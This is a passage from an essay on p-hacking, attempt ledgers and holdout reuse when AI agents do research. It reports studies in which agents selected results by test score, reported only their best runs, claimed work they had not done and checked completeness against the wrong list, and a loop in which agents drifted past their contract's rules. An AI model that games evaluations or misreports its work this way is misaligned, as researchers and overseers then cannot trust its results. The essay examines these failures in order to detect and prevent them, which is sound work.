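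Suppose that a random pick is significant 5% of the time, that 60% of runs contain at least one significant specification, and that agents report a significant finding in 27% of runs. Agents then exceed the random rate by 22 percentage points out of a possible 55, so the strength of selection is 40%. Overlap among specifications lowers the best-pick rate (60% here) but doesn't affect the comparison. If the strength stays the same as the budget grows, agents have more specifications to choose from but don't select more strongly. If it rises, having spare attempts makes them select more strongly.

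The experiment would have to test each budget of attempts with at least two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that makes clear which result the user hopes for. If the instructions are the problem, the neutral agents' false-positive rate should stay near 5% even with 1,000 attempts. The experiment should also distinguish between allowing agents to use their full budget and requiring them to, because an agent allowed 1,000 analyses might stop at 50. Each run would need its own null dataset, since a chance pattern in a shared one would affect every agent that analysed it.

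The researchers would need about 430 runs at each budget to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 10% from 5%. That comes to roughly 480,000 specifications for each set of instructions, which would cost about $8,000 at 1.7 cents each. The largest budget would account for nine-tenths of that cost. They would have to repeat the experiment for each agent they wanted to test, because the instruction that took Claude Code from 10% to 90% took Codex only from 15% to 25%.

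## Whether attempts can be counted and fresh data obtained

The experiment with four budgets depends on a log of every attempt, which readers of ordinary research don't have. Caps, charges and most corrections also require a ledger, a complete record of attempts that includes the unreported ones. The alternative is to test the final claim once on data that the search did not use, so that nobody needs to count the attempts.

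### What reviewers miss in a finished report

Most of the reports that Miao and colleagues collected from agents with opposing beliefs passed review, even though their conclusions conflicted. The AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40 (78%). Pass rates were similar whichever belief the agent held. The reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis, about as detailed as a published paper.

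The human reviewers agreed only modestly (0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the 78% is uncertain. But stricter reviewers would not have solved the problem, because the summaries left out the discarded specifications.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which results to report. They took five versions of a machine-learning project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that version before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score is a form of p-hacking, because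 researchers are supposed to use test data only for the final evaluation. According to an extract from *Science*'s May 2026 coverage, reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), the misbehaviour took a lot of sleuthing to find.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much logs and code help. They asked a language model to look for four faults, including selection by test score. For each fault, the model reviewed 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

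| Fault | Material reviewed | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by test score | Paper alone | 32% | 25% |
| Selection by test score | Paper, logs and code | 67% | 27% |
| All four faults | Paper alone | 47% | 44% |
| All four faults | Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did little better than guessing. Given the logs and code, it found most of the faults, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 papers reported a result selected by its test score, a reviewer with the logs would flag 67 of them and 243 of the other 900, so nearly four in five flags would be wrong. The reviewer was an inexpensive model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. But even a perfect reviewer would only answer yes or no, and correcting for repeated attempts requires knowing how many there were.

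### What agents record about their own work

An agent could keep the ledger itself, but agents often document their work poorly. In *Into the Unknown*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. The instructions required each agent to hand in files such as a plan written before the evaluation, training logs and a record of attempted work. Of the 135 submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records. That count covers every kind of missing file, so it doesn't show how many lacked a usable record of attempts.

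An AI judge also found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, but it was also the judge.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed twice as many as the original judge had, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order. The figure of 114 therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judge, while the differences between agents depend on it less.

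They also checked 256 numerical claims by hand. Among the numbers without proper support, about four in five were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of these. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better checker, which also examines whether the surrounding text matches the source. Human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified, though it could certify only about a quarter of all claims.

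Checks like this trace a reported number back to its source. If an agent runs an experiment 20 times and reports only the best run, the check will match the number to its output file without revealing the other 19 runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all.

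*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. The experiment's ledger, the largest so far, links 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. Agents who audited headline findings against those files reproduced every claim they tested. But each entry starts from a reported number, so this ledger too omits attempts that no study reported. Someone could search the code, data and chat logs in the public archive for abandoned runs, if the agents saved them.

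The agents had less reason than usual to hide failures, because the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit doesn't replace a ledger, but it weakens the motive for selective reporting, which a ledger alone doesn't do.

An agent's own check that its records are complete can also miss runs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two sizes, but the program that launched the experiments included only one size. The agent then based its completeness check on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The check showed that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. A ledger of attempts would have the same weakness if the agent that made the attempts also decided what belonged on the list.

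### A search with a locked evaluator

Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, designed a loop that leaves less to the agent. It uses four files:

1. A written contract states the goal, the rules and the number of experiments.
2. A script contains the method, and it is the only program the agent may edit.
3. A locked evaluator runs the script on fixed data and returns one score.
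4. A log has a row for every attempt, with its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

The agent fills in the log, but the system also saves the code for each attempt, so anybody can rerun an entry to check its score. Because the evaluator is fixed, an agent can't improve its score by changing the sample or the measure of success, but it can still ignore instructions written in ordinary language. Shin's contract prohibited combining the chosen method with others, and all three searches drifted towards doing so. The contract had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. A reader can see in the log when the drift began.

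Shin tested the loop on the problem of how best to combine 23 professional forecasts of growth in the euro area. After the searches ended, he assembled a holdout of 36 later quarters and scored each final method on it once. The table gives the forecast errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Search | Attempts logged | Error on search data | Error on holdout |
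|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

The three searches made similar numbers of attempts, yet the gap between the two scores was 0.09 in the first and about 0.3 in the other two. The second search had the largest gap and still produced the best method. A correction based only on the number of attempts would have been almost the same for all three searches, so it would have missed the differences that the holdout revealed.

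The log is complete only within each search. A researcher who ran ten searches and published three could show a complete log for each of the three without revealing the other seven. Shin's loop makes honest counting easy, but a sceptic could be sure there were no unreported searches only if someone else controlled the data or the computers.

### Attempts by other teams

Ledgers that are each accurate can still mislead when taken together. If each of the 42 human teams in the immigration study had tested a false claim once and recorded the attempt accurately, every ledger would show a single attempt, however likely it was that at least one team would get a false positive. Readers also could not tell from the ledgers how much the teams' analyses overlapped.

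The immigration study brought its teams together, so the organisers knew how many there were. Normally, researchers download a public dataset over many years without knowing of each other. Some also read earlier papers based on the same data and choose their questions accordingly. Their analyses then depend on results they never computed, and no team's ledger would include those.

*Symposium* (2026) proposes that a small research community keep a shared, durable record of what its agents have done. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests publishing an agent's exact iterative process along with its results. Both would help count attempts by people who take part, but not attempts on a file that thousands of outsiders have already downloaded. The true number of attempts on such data probably can't be recovered, so any correction has to rest on a guess.

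### One test on untouched data

With a holdout, nobody has to guess how many attempts were made. If a researcher settles on a claim before looking at the holdout data and tests it there once at the 5% level, a false claim will pass 5% of the time, whether the search that produced it took ten attempts or ten million.

In the 1,000-drug example, 20 independent attempts at each drug left 577 useless drugs and 100 working ones, a false discovery rate of 85%. If each of these drugs then gets one fresh trial with 80% power, 29 useless and 80 working drugs pass, and the rate falls to 27%. After 100 attempts at each drug, the same final trial gives a rate of 36%, which equals the rate for a single attempt with no search, and further searching can't raise it.

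When no new data are available, the researcher has to set aside some of the existing data, which reduces the power of the final test. If a test on the full data has 80% power, holding back half of the data for the final test reduces its power to 51%. A Bonferroni correction on the full data reduces power to the same level at about nine attempts, and to 25% at 100 attempts. Holding back half therefore preserves more power than correction only if the search is equivalent to more than about nine independent attempts and settles on the right claim using the other half.

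The agent must also have no access to the holdout data. Lee and colleagues' judge flagged 23 of the 135 submissions for using held-out data during development. Shin avoided this by assembling the later quarters only after the search, but he points out a subtler leak, since a language model may have learned about those years in training. An agent trained on text about the 2020 recession could favour methods that happen to cope with it. Only data from after the model's training are certain to be fresh.

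### How a holdout wears out

Few researchers abandon a project after a disappointing holdout result. Most revise the method and test it again, so the second version depends partly on the holdout.

The damage can be much larger than repeated testing alone would cause. Take a holdout of *n* = 1,000 records, each with a yes or no answer decided by a coin toss, so that no method can truly do better than 50%. An analyst submits *k* lists of random guesses and sees the score of each. She reverses every list that scored below 50%, so that all of them now agree with the holdout slightly more than half the time, about 51.3% on average. Then she takes a majority vote across the lists for each record. The small advantages add up:

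| Lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

The best single list shows how large the error is when the analyst fixes all her queries in advance. It is roughly √(ln *k* / 2*n*), which hardly grows with *k*. The majority vote is adaptive, because she builds it from the earlier scores, and its error is roughly 0.3 × √(*k*/*n*) while *k* is small compared with *n*. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 without increasing the error takes about twice as many records for the best single list and a hundred times as many for the majority vote.

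An agent that keeps each change that raises its score does something similar, but less efficiently. It mostly proposes changes that might really work, which is one reason reused benchmarks have held up better than this table suggests. The table describes the worst case, and someone who guards a holdout can't be sure how close a given agent will come to it.

Several techniques make a holdout last longer by revealing less about it with each use. The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, compares a method's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst gets only the training score, which she could have calculated herself. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised margin, she gets the holdout score with random noise added, and this counts towards a fixed limit on such answers. She can test an enormous number of methods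 as long as few of them turn out to overfit.

Under the Ladder, a method Blum and Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards, entrants receive a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise they learn only that they have not improved enough. The majority vote described above then fails, because almost none of the random lists gets its own score. The error of the best announced score grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but it shrinks only with the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes eight times as many records instead of the usual four.

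Sun and colleagues go further in REUSE, a method for agents that improve themselves. In each round the agent learns only which of its proposed changes the system accepted, if any. Its next proposals can depend on the holdout only through that history of decisions, and the possible histories can be counted. With eight proposals per round, about 2.3 trillion histories lead to five accepted changes by round 100. REUSE divides its error budget among all possible histories, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

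The required evidence grows only with the logarithm of the divisor, so dividing by trillions is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the old and new versions of a program give different outcomes on 10% of tasks. At that point in the search, by Sun and colleagues' formula, a change must raise the success rate by about 7 percentage points to pass on 2,000 tasks, or 3 points on 10,000. A single planned test on 2,000 tasks would need just over 1 point. In their experiment with the forest data, none of the changes REUSE accepted were false improvements, compared with 20.7% under the worst of the other methods, and its final programs were within 0.04 points of the best.

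Hardt and Ullman proved in 2014, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method of this kind can accurately answer more than roughly *n*³ adaptively chosen questions about *n* records with many attributes. Steinke and Ullman lowered the limit to roughly *n*² a year later. For 1,000 records that is on the order of a million questions, which used to be a purely theoretical concern but would now cost about $17,000 at the 1.7 cents per specification that Miao and colleagues paid. The proof assumes an analyst who designs her questions to extract the data, so ordinary research would not reach the limit so soon.

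### Where fresh data are cheap and where they are not

The simplest way to deal with an overused holdout is to replace it, which takes almost no effort in some fields. Luo and colleagues asked their two systems to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles". A program can generate as many new sequences as needed, so each claim could have its own holdout. Most experiments by the 936 agents used language models with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for others to train or test again.

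Retraining a model with a new random seed shows whether an improvement depended on luck in training, but if the test questions stay the same, the method may still be fitted to them. A claim about a training method therefore needs both new runs and new questions. New runs are expensive for large models, so research on them starts to resemble medicine, where researchers can get fresh data but have to pay for every patient.

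Forecasters have to wait for each new quarter of data. Shin's best method had errors 19% smaller than those of the simple average on the holdout, but its one-sided p-value was 0.13 because 36 quarters are too few for a powerful test. If its advantage stayed the same, the method would need about ten more years of data to reach significance at the 5% level.

Finance has the same difficulty. A trading strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 31 years of new returns to pass a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, and one with a ratio of 1 needs about eight. Few investors will wait that long, and the market may have changed by then. They can test a strategy on other countries' markets instead, but markets in different countries tend to rise and fall together, so the new data are less independent than they look.

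National surveys fall somewhere in between. An organisation that has already published all its responses can't make them fresh again, and the next survey may be years away. Before releasing that survey, it could hold back the data from a random share of respondents and either test submitted claims on it or release it in batches, as Lock Before Reveal requires. Whoever runs the tests would still need to count how often researchers use the reserved data, but that is much easier than counting every analysis people have tried on their own computers.
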